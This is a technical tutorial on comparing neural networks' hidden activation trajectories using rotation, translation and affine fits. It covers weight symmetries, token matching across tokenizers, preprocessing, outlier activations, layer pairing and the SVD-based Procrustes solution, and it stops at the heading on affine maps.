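# Comparing the hidden representations of neural networks by rotating and translating their activation trajectories

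## Activation trajectories and why two networks use different coordinates

A neural network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it holds a list of numbers, one for each of its units, called the hidden state or activation vector. Two networks that receive the same inputs each produce their own collection of hidden states. Comparing such collections is a standard problem in machine learning and in neuroscience, where one of the "networks" may be a set of recorded brain cells. To test whether two collections have the same structure, a researcher can shift and rotate one until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measure the remaining difference. This is called a Procrustes fit. A looser version allows any affine map, which may also stretch, shear or flatten the collection.

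X is the n × d matrix of states from network A, with one row per matched state, and Y is the corresponding matrix from network B. An orthogonal fit predicts Y as XR + b, where R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and b is a translation. An affine fit replaces R with an unconstrained matrix W.

The rows usually come in some order, which can follow time steps, the tokens of a text or the layers of the network. An ordered sequence of hidden states is called an activation trajectory.

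### Three kinds of trajectory

A recurrent network applies the same update rule, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), at every step, where x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state. Its trajectory is the sequence h_1, h_2, h_3, .... Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of such networks on small tasks. In one task, the network has three input channels, each carrying zeros most of the time with an occasional pulse of +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must hold the value of the last pulse on its own channel, so there are eight possible combinations of output values. The hidden states, plotted over time, roughly traced out the eight corners of a cube.

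In a language model, a trajectory can instead follow the order of the text. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The vectors at one layer, taken in token order, form a path x_1, x_2, …, x_n. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply these paths bend in Google's Gemma-2-27B. They computed the step from each token to the next, v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and then the angle between consecutive steps, which is zero where the path is straight. Across 600 narrative passages, the paths grew straighter with depth, most of all in layers 15 to 25. The effect shrank when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each passage. The shape of a token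 path therefore depends on word order as well as on the network, which is one reason to give both networks identical text.

The third ordering follows one token upwards through the layers. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has twelve blocks, so each token position passes through thirteen states of 768 numbers each, counting the initial embedding. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, builds one average path for each word of the vocabulary. Suppose "dog" occurs twice in the corpus, once after "the" and once after "her". The model has to predict "dog" at the positions of "the" and "her", so Quemy averages the states at those two positions layer by layer. The resulting path starts at the mean embedding of "the" and "her" and ends at the vector from which the model predicts "dog". For the averaged paths, an affine map explained between 57% and 91% of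 the step from one layer to the next, and allowing a nonlinear map added only one to three percentage points. Quemy puts the non-affine share of the steps at a median of 17% for individual states, against about 3% for the averages, so a comparison of averaged trajectories can hide nonlinearity in the individual states.

### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

Subtracting one network's activation matrix from the other's, unit by unit, fails as a comparison even when the networks differ only in the order of their units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that two such networks are identical for every practical purpose, yet the difference between their matrices is almost never zero. The order of the units is an accident of training, and often the choice of axes is too.

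A network with two hidden units shows this. Suppose the network is linear, the hidden state for some input is h = (3, 1), and the output is h multiplied by the weights v = (2, 5), which gives 3·2 + 1·5 = 11. Now rotate the state by 90° with the matrix

Q = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ]

so that hQ = (−1, 3). The rotation also turns the weights into Qᵀv = (−5, 2), and the output is (−1)(−5) + 3·2 = 11, as before. A second input with state (1, 2) gives 12 in the old network, and in the new one, where its state is (−2, 1), it gives 12 again. This works for every input because (hQ)(Qᵀv) = h(QQᵀ)v = hv. The layer before the hidden state has to output hQ in place of h, which only means multiplying its own weights by Q. The result is an ordinary network with ordinary weights, and no test of inputs and outputs can tell it from the original.

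A unit-by-unit comparison gets this pair badly wrong. The squared distance between (3, 1) and (−1, 3) is 20, while the squared distance between (3, 1) and (0, 0) is only 10, so an exact functional copy counts as a worse match than a network whose units always output zero. However, the distances between states are the same in both networks, and Procrustes fits rely on this. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 2) are √5 apart, and so are (−1, 3) and (−2, 1).

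A linear network allows even more freedom, because any invertible matrix M can replace Q if the next layer's weights absorb M⁻¹. One network's states can therefore be a stretched and sheared version of the other's. Adding a constant shift b to the states also leaves the output unchanged if we subtract bv from the next layer's bias.

In practice, the coordinates of separately trained networks can differ by something close to a pure rotation. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) trained the same autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Here that layer had two units, so the states could be plotted directly. The coordinates differed from run to run, but the distances between the images' states stayed roughly the same, so a nearly distance-preserving map related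 the spaces from different runs. Moschella adds that this holds only for the region the data occupy and may break down for inputs unlike those in training.

### Which changes of coordinates are exact, and where

Most networks have nonlinear units, which limit what the next weights can undo. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose we add ReLUs to the two-unit network. The original state (3, 1) passes through them unchanged, but the rotated state (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3), and the output drops from 11 to 6. No later weights can correct this for all inputs, because the ReLU has erased the negative number.

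In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified, for several kinds of unit, every invertible matrix that can be applied before the nonlinearity and undone by another matrix after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For sigmoid units, only permutations do. For ReLUs, the qualifying matrices are permutations combined with positive rescaling of each unit. For example, two ReLUs with activations (3, 1) and outgoing weights (2, 5) produce an output of 11. Doubling the first unit's activation and halving its outgoing weight gives activations (6, 1) and weights (1, 5), and the output is still 11.

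They also tested a small image classifier by transforming one layer's weights at random, freezing the network up to that layer and training the rest for another 50 passes over the data. The later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation.

In a transformer the residual stream allows more. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream without changing any output, and the proof follows a token through the network:

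1. Multiply the embeddings by Q, so that the token enters as hQ instead of h.
2. Before a block reads the stream, a step named RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size. Rotation does not alter size, so normalising hQ gives the normalised h, rotated by Q.
3. Multiply the block's reading weights by Qᵀ. The two rotations cancel, and the block computes what it always did.
4. Multiply the block's writing weights by Q. Its output now arrives already rotated and adds correctly to the rotated stream.
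5. Multiply the final output weights by Qᵀ.

Ashkboos and colleagues use this result to shrink a model. They rotate each stretch of the stream onto its principal components and delete the components with the least variance.

The learned gains in real normalisation layers complicate step 2, because each gain multiplies one coordinate and so belongs to a particular axis. Folding the gains into the reading weights that follow leaves the function unchanged and makes the rotation exact. In models that use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, the weights also have to absorb that subtraction. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that an RMSNorm model with its gains left in place admits only permutations and sign flips of individual coordinates, so long as no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer. None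 did in the five public models that Sweeney checked. A LayerNorm model with its gains left in place admits only permutations and one flip of all signs together.

Sweeney confirmed these relabellings by computer, applying random admissible ones to seven models. The output scores moved by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by more than 100. Sweeney also took an adapter, a small set of weight changes that gives one language model 94.5% accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and transferred it to a relabelled copy of the same model. The copy scored 94.4% when the transfer accounted for both the permutation and the signs, but only 52.3% when it left out the signs, which is no better than the model without any adapter.

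The folding trick does not work for transformers that normalise a block's output just before adding it to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that the gain in that position breaks the rotation symmetry.

The rotation must also be the same at every layer, because every block adds to one shared stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that using different rotations at consecutive layers requires an extra matrix on the residual path, which an ordinary transformer does not have. If two transformers were rotated copies of each other, a single R would therefore fit all their layers. Layer trajectories that match only when R is refitted at each layer show a looser kind of agreement.

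Other parts of a transformer have their own symmetries, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes for each component. The table summarizes the cases.

| Where the states come from | Changes that other weights can undo exactly |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible map |
| Sigmoid units | Permutation |
| ReLU units | Permutation and positive rescaling of each unit |
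| Queries and keys, or values, inside one attention head of a model like GPT-2 | Any invertible map |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains left in place | Permutation and separate sign flips |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains left in place | Permutation and one common sign flip |
| Residual stream, normalisation folded into the weights | Any rotation or reflection |

A symmetry shows only that a network's input–output behaviour does not determine its axes. Training can still favour some axes over others, and there is evidence that the axes of language models are not completely arbitrary.

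### From the strictest map to the loosest

Williams and colleagues give a general method for comparing two sets of states, in which choosing a symmetry means choosing which maps to allow. The two sets are equivalent if an allowed map carries one exactly onto the other. Otherwise, the method measures the gap that remains after the best allowed map, so the result depends on which maps are allowed.

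| Family | Prediction of Y | What it treats as irrelevant | What still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | XP | The order of the units | The response of every single unit |
| Orthogonal | XR + b | The position of the cloud and the direction of its axes | All distances between states |
| Orthogonal with scale | sXR + b | Overall size as well | Angles and ratios of distances |
| Affine | XW + b | Stretching and shearing too, and any directions that W drops | Whatever a linear readout can recover |
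| Nonlinear | f(X) | Any bending that f permits | Depends on f |

Each family contains the one above it, so the best map from a lower row matches the states used for fitting at least as well as the best map from a higher row. A good score therefore means less as the family grows. For states of 768 numbers, R has 294,528 free parameters and W has 589,824. If f can be any function and no two states of network A coincide, some f sends every state of A exactly to its partner in B, whatever the two networks do, so the score is uninformative.

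The families only partly match the exact symmetries. Doubling the first unit of the ReLU network moves the states (3, 1) and (1, 2) to (6, 1) and (2, 2), which increases the distance between them from √5 to √17. No rotation can reverse that, and adding an overall scale factor does not help once there are more than two states to match. Two ReLU networks with identical behaviour can therefore fail a Procrustes fit and pass an affine one. The opposite error is also possible, because a Procrustes fit allows rotations that a ReLU layer could never undo. A rotation is still the natural first choice for the residual stream of a transformer.

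A linear layer can absorb a translation of its input into its bias. But RMSNorm rescales each vector according to its length, which a translation changes, and later weights cannot in general correct for this. Including a translation b in a fit to the residual stream is mostly a convenience that removes a difference in averages the researcher has decided not to count.

### Where the method came from

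The mathematics used to align these networks predates them. In 1966 Peter Schönemann published a short, closed-form general solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem in *Psychometrika*, a journal of psychological measurement. Papers on neural representations, such as *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), still cite it. In 1975 John Gower extended the approach from two configurations to many by rotating them all towards a common average.

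In the 2010s, language researchers applied the idea to word vectors, which are learned so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for numbers and animals formed similar patterns in English and Spanish. They suggested that "a rotation and scaling" might connect the two spaces. To test this, they took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with their translations, fitted a linear map by least squares, and used it to translate the next 1,000 words. With vectors trained on billions of words, the nearest Spanish vector was the right translation for 53% of English words, and the right translation was among the nearest five for 75%. The map they fitted was not a rotation. In their smaller English–Spanish experiment, the best results came from English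 vectors of 800 numbers and Spanish vectors of 200, so the map had to discard directions.

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, argued that the map should be orthogonal. Their first-guess accuracy in translating from English to Italian was 43%, compared with 34% for Mikolov's method, though part of the gain may come from their new way of picking the best candidate word rather than from the rotation. Their more telling result was 40% accuracy without the expert dictionary, using only words spelled identically in both languages as matched pairs.

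*Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps in the neighbourhoods of different words, such as "multivitamins", and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were. A single global map can therefore score well even when the relationship is nonlinear. The same is true of a single R or W fitted across all the states of two networks.

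### Three meanings of "same structure"

Each word has one fixed vector, so comparing two sets of word vectors only requires checking whether the two clouds of points have the same shape. Hidden states also change over time, and the network uses them to produce its output, so "same structure" can also mean that the states change in the same way or that the networks use them in the same way.

In the plainest sense, two networks are the same if their trajectories have the *same shape*, meaning that matched states lie close together after an allowed map. In a stronger sense, they are the same if they follow the *same rule of movement*. Suppose network A updates its state by F and network B by G. They follow the same rule if there is a one-to-one relabelling φ of states such that φ(F(h, x)) = G(φ(h), x) for every state h of A and input x. This means that relabelling a state and then taking a step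 gives the same result as taking a step and then relabelling. Mathematicians call such a φ a conjugacy.

Networks can trace differently shaped trajectories while performing a task in much the same way, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues found with recurrent networks. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, covering four architectures, two activation functions and several sizes, with 30 random seeds for every configuration. On the three-channel memory task, they first compared the shapes of the trajectories using a score that measures linear agreement between two sets of states. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, though all had learned the task. They then examined the fixed points, which are the states that the update rule leaves unchanged. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of outputs, and unstable ones between them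 that route the state from one stable point to another. The researchers nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and compared the resulting maps of routes. These maps looked much alike across all the architectures. The comparison left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so the reported agreement is a little stronger than it would be across all the networks.

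Maheswaranathan and colleagues also report that a trained and an untrained network of the same type can look more alike in shape than two trained networks of different types. So shape alone can reflect the architecture more than what the network has learned.

Networks whose trajectories have the same shape can also follow different rules for updating their states. For example, one network might generate a steady oscillation internally while another copies the same oscillation from its input. Their states could coincide exactly on undisturbed runs. If both states are disturbed, the second network returns to its original trajectory at the next step, but the disturbance may persist in the first for a long time.

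The last meaning is the *same role in producing the output*. Activations may vary a great deal along a direction in state space without affecting anything downstream. For example, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes any amount added equally to all of them. Two models that use LayerNorm could differ enormously in that direction, which would spoil a fit, and still give identical answers. Two clouds can also match closely even though the later weights of one network don't use the direction on which the other's answer depends.

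The comparison tests these meanings in turn. To test for the same shape, researchers fit a Procrustes or affine map to matched states and check the fit against chance. To test for the same rule of movement, they check whether the fitted map also carries one network's next state onto the other's, including after a disturbance. To test for the same role in the output, they have to intervene by putting the mapped states of one network into the other while it runs and checking whether the second network still gives the right answer.

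## Collecting matched states from two networks

A Procrustes or affine fit moves row i of X towards row i of Y, so the two rows have to hold the networks' responses to the same input. If two recurrent networks receive the same input sequence, the researcher can simply pair their states by time step. Matching states from two language models takes more work, because the models usually split the same text into different tokens and often differ in depth and width.

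### Choosing the inputs

A fit covers only the inputs the networks received, and the score can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) started from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They rotated the states of four vision models towards a common average and measured how far each model's state for each image remained from that average. They then compared the vision models with language models given the captions. The vision–language similarity was up to twice as high on images where the vision models agreed with one another as on other images. Removing the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the score for every pairing of a vision model with a language model.

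A researcher who drops "noisy" inputs after looking at the residuals can improve the score without learning anything new about the networks, so the rule for choosing inputs has to be set before the fit.

### Matching tokens when the tokenizers differ

If two models share a tokenizer, each token can supply one row. Otherwise one model may read "1989" as a single token while the other reads "198" and then "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, match the two sequences by their text:

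1. Compare the next token of each model. If the text is the same, pair the two states and move on.
2. If it differs, add another token to whichever piece of text is shorter and compare again. Here "198" grows into "1989".
3. Once the pieces match, keep the state at the last token of each piece and drop the rest.

The procedure keeps the last token of each piece because a token in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last has access to the whole piece. For each of two pairs of models, the procedure aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts. Most of the failures were chat-formatted texts with emojis, curly quotation marks or other special characters. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four models at once by always lengthening the shortest piece.

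Character positions can serve the same purpose. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) splits the text only where both tokenizers have a token boundary. If one model reads "formula" as "for", "m", "ula" and the other as "form", "ula", the text splits after "form". This gives two matched pieces, while matching whole words would give one.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, use a looser rule that keeps every token of the first model. They pair each one with the first token of the second model that ends at the same character or later. In the "1989" example, this rule pairs both "198" and "9" with "1989". Two rows of X then share one row of Y, and in the first pair the second model has already processed a digit that the first has not. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also warns that tokenizers can attach a space to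 a neighbouring token, which shifts the character positions.

The simplest option is to keep only strings that are single tokens in every model, but this can leave very little data. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary cut the shared set from 3,471 strings to 152.

### Words, sentences and what averaging removes

Models trained on different languages have almost no text in common, so the researcher has to match translations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, gave parallel sentences to nine small models, each trained on a single language. They compared all 36 pairs using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, and built the rows in three ways:

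- **Word-aligned:** software finds which words translate each other, and each word's row is the average of its tokens' states.
- **Mean pooling:** each sentence's row is the average over all its tokens.
- **Position-weighted pooling:** later tokens count for more. In a sentence of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The table gives the average scores at the last layer. For the shuffled scores, Zhou and colleagues paired sentences with the wrong translations.

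| Rows | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word-aligned | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Mean pooling | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Position-weighted pooling | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The models and texts were the same throughout, so changing the definition of a row was enough to double the score. The choice of text mattered far less, with mean-pooled averages for the four collections of sentences ranging from 0.68 to 0.72. Pooling also raised the shuffled scores, but by much less than the unshuffled ones, so it brings out agreement that depends on the meaning of the sentences.

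Word order is one likely reason for the low word-aligned scores. An English model reads "red" in "red car" before the noun, while a French model reads "rouge" in "voiture rouge" after it, so the states for these translated words follow different contexts. Averaging the states over each sentence removes much of this mismatch.

Pooling also removes the path that the states take from token to token. Suppose network A passes through the states (4, 0) and (0, 2) on a two-token sentence, and network B through (1, 1) and (3, 1). The first path is more than twice as long as the second, yet both have the mean (2, 1), so the networks match perfectly after pooling. A high score on pooled states is therefore evidence that two networks arrange whole sentences similarly, but not that their states move in the same way between tokens. Averaging can also make a relationship look more linear than it is, as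 it did with Quemy's layer paths.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) use the state at the final token of each prompt instead of averaging. The final token is the only position with access to the whole prompt. Like averaging, this gives one row per text, so it leaves out the path over tokens.

### Trajectories of different length or speed

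Two networks, or one network on two runs, can follow similar paths at different speeds. In *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Goudar and Buonomano (2018) tested whether a recurrent network does this when given spoken digits that they had artificially stretched or compressed. Pairing the states by step number would compare the middle of a word in one recording with its end in the other. They instead matched each time point in the altered recording to the corresponding point in the original.

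This amounts to rescaling every trajectory to run from 0% to 100% of its duration. Rescaling works well if one trajectory is uniformly faster, but *Separating Timing, Movement Conditions and Individual Differences* (2016), a study of human movement, found that peaks of acceleration stayed misaligned afterwards. If both trajectories contain recognisable events, the researcher can align these events and stretch time evenly between them. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026) does this with events such as the appearance of an image and the start of a movement. The stretching changes the timing of the recorded activity but not its values.

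Dynamic time warping chooses the pairing from the states themselves. Given trajectories a_1, …, a_M and b_1, …, b_N, it finds the list of pairs (i, j) with the smallest total distance between a_i and b_j. As *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes, the list must start at (1, 1) and end at (M, N), and each step must advance i, j or both by one. Under these rules, the sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 have a total distance of zero, because the 0 in the first sequence can pair with both zeros in the second. A limit on |i − j| prevents extreme warps.

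Using this method on two networks is circular. The distance between a_i and b_j means little until both states are in the same coordinates, but the researcher is still trying to find the map between those coordinates. One can alternate between fitting R and re-pairing the states, but every round reduces the mismatch, even for unrelated trajectories. The controls therefore need to go through the same warping procedure as the real data.

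In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoid the circularity because they warp recorded robot-arm movements instead of hidden states, and the movements already share one set of coordinates. Their score measures whether scenes that a model represents similarly also involve similar movements. Across twelve models, higher scores correlated with more success at robot tasks, and the correlation stayed positive when they varied the warping. Warped and unwarped scores still may not be comparable, since warping could shift every score and leave the correlation positive.

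Warping also weakens the conclusion. A good fit after warping means only that the networks visit corresponding states in the same order, not that one step of network A corresponds to one step of network B, as a conjugacy requires.

### Centring, scaling and unequal widths

Researchers usually process both matrices before fitting, and most of these steps discard a difference that the fit could otherwise have detected.

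| Step | What it does | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts each column's mean | Differences in the average state |
| Overall scaling | Divides the matrix by the square root of its summed squares | Differences in overall size |
| Whitening | Gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations | Stretching and shearing |
| Principal components | Keeps the k directions with the most variance | Everything in the other directions |
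| Zero-padding | Adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix | Nothing |

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, centre and then scale both matrices before computing a Procrustes distance. Centring has the same effect as fitting the best translation b. It should come before scaling, since otherwise a large average state would count towards the size of the cloud.

Whitening changes the question much more. Suppose X is centred with covariance Σ, and Y = XW for some invertible W that stretches and shears the states badly. Whitening replaces X with XΣ^(−1/2) and Y with Y(WᵀΣW)^(−1/2). The map from one whitened matrix to the other is then

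R = Σ^(1/2) W (WᵀΣW)^(−1/2),

and multiplying out gives RᵀR = I, so R is orthogonal. A rotation now fits perfectly even though the original distances disagreed. A Procrustes fit to whitened states therefore tests for agreement up to an affine map, and it would be wrong to report it as evidence of matching distances. Whitening also amplifies noise: a direction with standard deviation 0.1 counts as much afterwards as one with standard deviation 10.

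Reducing the states to their principal components has the opposite weakness, because it can discard directions that vary little but still affect the output. It can also make the fit look better than it is by leaving out much of the mismatch. In four of the language pairs that Zhou and colleagues examined, around nine-tenths of the mismatch left after rotation lay outside the target's ten largest components.

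If the widths differ, an affine map needs no special treatment, because W can be rectangular. For a rotation, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues padded states of 1,280 numbers with 256 zeros to match a model with 1,536, which leaves all distances between states unchanged. Khosla and Williams point out that a formula for the Procrustes distance makes even this unnecessary:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

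Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖XᵀY‖_* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Padding with columns of zeros adds only zeros to these sums, so it doesn't change the result.

### A few very large activations

A common problem in language models is that a handful of activations can be far larger than the rest, and only whitening, among these steps, deals with it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the size of the first token's state in six models and found that it grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to one layer, after which the first token's state is nearly the same for every input.

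Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such a token must dominate the matrix of states. The largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix satisfies σ₁² ≥ M + αR_0, where M is the squared length of the first token's state, R_0 is the sum of the squared lengths of the other states, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the other states align with the first token's.

For example, suppose the first state in a 100-token text has length 1,000, while the other 99 have length 10 and average to zero. Then M is 1,000,000 and R_0 is only 9,900. Centring barely helps, because the first token still accounts for about 99% of the variance. A map could have an explained variance of 0.99 without capturing anything about the text, by predicting the first state correctly and the same average state for all the others.

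The size of the largest activations varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a maximum of 30 to 40 in OLMo-1124-7B. In models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them required hundreds.

Large activations can also lower a score if the two networks do not share them. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging over all tokens made almost any two words look identical, with a cosine similarity near 1.000, and therefore excluded the first token. Even then, a Procrustes score between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base was only 0.11–0.12 in the middle layers, compared with 0.95 for untrained copies of the same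 models. A score based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models (0.18–0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05–0.06), as expected. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low Procrustes scores to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and a few dozen words.

Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any state more than twice as long as the median state in its batch. They also scaled by the median length so that outliers would not determine the scale. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would also shrink the outlier dimensions, but the result depends on the choice of axes, so two networks whose states differed only by a rotation would no longer match.

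Excluding outliers removes states that the model uses. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the first token's state from growing in LLaMA3 8B, the model's attention heads stopped concentrating on that token. The safest approach is to report the fit both with and without the outliers.

### Which layers to pair

For two networks with the same number of layers, the obvious choice is to pair layers of equal depth. If the numbers differ, the usual choice is to match relative depth, pairing layer l of the target with layer ⌊l·L_s/L_t⌋ of the source, where L_s and L_t are the numbers of layers in the source and target. With a 28-layer source and a 16-layer target, this pairs layer 8 of the target with layer 14 of the source. Counting back from the output would pair layer 8 of the target with layer 20 of the source.

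Sudakov and colleagues compared such rules with a learned one on 42 ordered pairs of models. Their method predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers. For models of comparable size, the predicted state's nearest neighbour was the true target state 83% of the time, compared with 73% for relative depth and 72% for counting back from the output. Restricting each target layer to a single source layer made the results worse. Much of the learned weight lay close to the relative-depth line, so relative depth is a reasonable default. However, their map between states is nonlinear and the layer weights change with the prompt, so the improvement may not hold for a plain rotation.

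Comparing only the last layers is simple but can overstate how similar two models are. Zhou and colleagues compared last layers for models with 16 to 28 layers. When they compared two English models of equal depth layer by layer, similarity was high at the embedding and the final layer but dipped in the middle.

Another option is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages CKA over all such pairs. This average includes pairs nobody would expect to match, such as one model's first layer and the other's last. Reporting only the best pair inflates the score. Reporting the scores for all pairs is more informative than reporting either the average or the best pair alone.

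If the trajectory runs over layers, a difference in depth causes the same problem as a difference in speed. Choosing the layer pairing that fits best is then a form of time-warping, and it weakens the conclusion in the same way.

### What to record

To repeat a comparison, another researcher would need:

- the exact model checkpoints and their numerical precision
- the inputs, the rule that selected them, and any chat template or special tokens added to them
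- the point in the network where the states were read, including whether it comes before or after normalisation
- the definition of a row, the matching procedure, the share of the text it failed to match, and the final number of rows
- the pooling formula and the tokens it leaves out
- any time-warping, with its limits, and whether the controls received it too
- the rule for excluding outliers and the number of states it removed
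- the preprocessing steps in order, and the rows used to compute means, scales and principal components
- every layer pair tried, including those left out of the results
- the random seeds, and the split between the rows used for fitting and those held back for testing

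## Fitting a translation, a rotation and a general affine map

Once each row of X is paired with a row of Y, fitting a map means choosing R and b so that the mapped states of network A lie as close as possible to their paired states in network B. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared distances between pairs, ‖XR + b − Y‖², with b added to every row. For both rotations and affine maps, linear algebra gives the exact minimum without gradient descent or a starting guess.

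### The translation

Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean states of the two networks. For any given R, the best translation is b = ȳ − x̄R, which puts the mean of the mapped states on the mean of B's states. Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019), in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, prove this by showing that a translation that leaves a gap g between the two means adds exactly n‖g‖² to the sum of squared distances, where n is the number of matched states.

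The researcher can therefore subtract each network's mean, fit the rotation to what remains, and then compute b. From here on, X and Y stand for the centred matrices.

### The rotation

Expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is ‖X‖² and not ‖XR‖² because a rotation leaves lengths alone. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. The matrix XᵀY is a d × d table of how strongly each coordinate of A varies together with each coordinate of B.

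1. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0, the singular values.
2. Substitute this into the trace. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀRᵀU.
3. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_ddσ_d is therefore at most T = σ₁ + … + σ_d.
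4. The trace equals T when Z is the identity matrix, and solving VᵀRᵀU = I gives R = UVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are pairs of directions, one in each network's space, along which the two sets of states vary together. R turns each direction in A onto its paired direction in B. The remaining mismatch is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2T, the formula Khosla and Williams use for networks of unequal width.

*On the closed-form solution of the rotation matrix* (Myronenko and Song, 2009) describes how different fields kept rediscovering this result. Schönemann solved the general problem in 1966. Hanson and Norris solved the version without reflections in 1981, and Umeyama, unaware of both earlier solutions, solved it again in 1991. The same calculation is also known as the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm, and it appears in computer vision as part of the "absolute orientation" problem.

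### Reflections

The matrix UVᵀ can turn out to be a reflection, in which case its determinant is −1. To forbid this, reverse the sign of the last pair of directions:

R = U diag(1, …, 1, −1) Vᵀ.

The correction reverses the direction with the smallest singular value because this reduces the trace least, from T to T − 2σ_d. Lawrence and colleagues prove that no rotation gives a larger trace.

There is usually no reason to forbid reflections when comparing neural networks, unlike when comparing molecules, where a molecule and its mirror image can be different substances. Hosseini and colleagues allow reflections because relabelling a network's units can produce one. For example, swapping two units exchanges two axes, which is a reflection.

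### The scale

If one network's states are larger overall, the fit can include a scale factor s and predict Y as sXR. The sum of squared distances becomes s²‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2sT, which is smallest at

s = T/‖X‖².

The best R stays the same, because s only multiplies the term that R already maximises. (In Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, the scale is the reciprocal of this one, because their formula divides by it.)

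Explained variance is R² = 1 − (remaining mismatch)/‖Y‖². The symbol is conventional and has nothing to do with the matrix R. For a rotation with the best scale, it simplifies to

R² = T²/(‖X‖²‖Y‖²).

If the researcher forbids reflections and UVᵀ is a reflection, T − 2σ_d replaces T in both formulas. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses the complete fit (translation, scale and an orthogonal matrix) to align results from five language models and from human ratings to a common template of ten points in a plane.

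### The affine map

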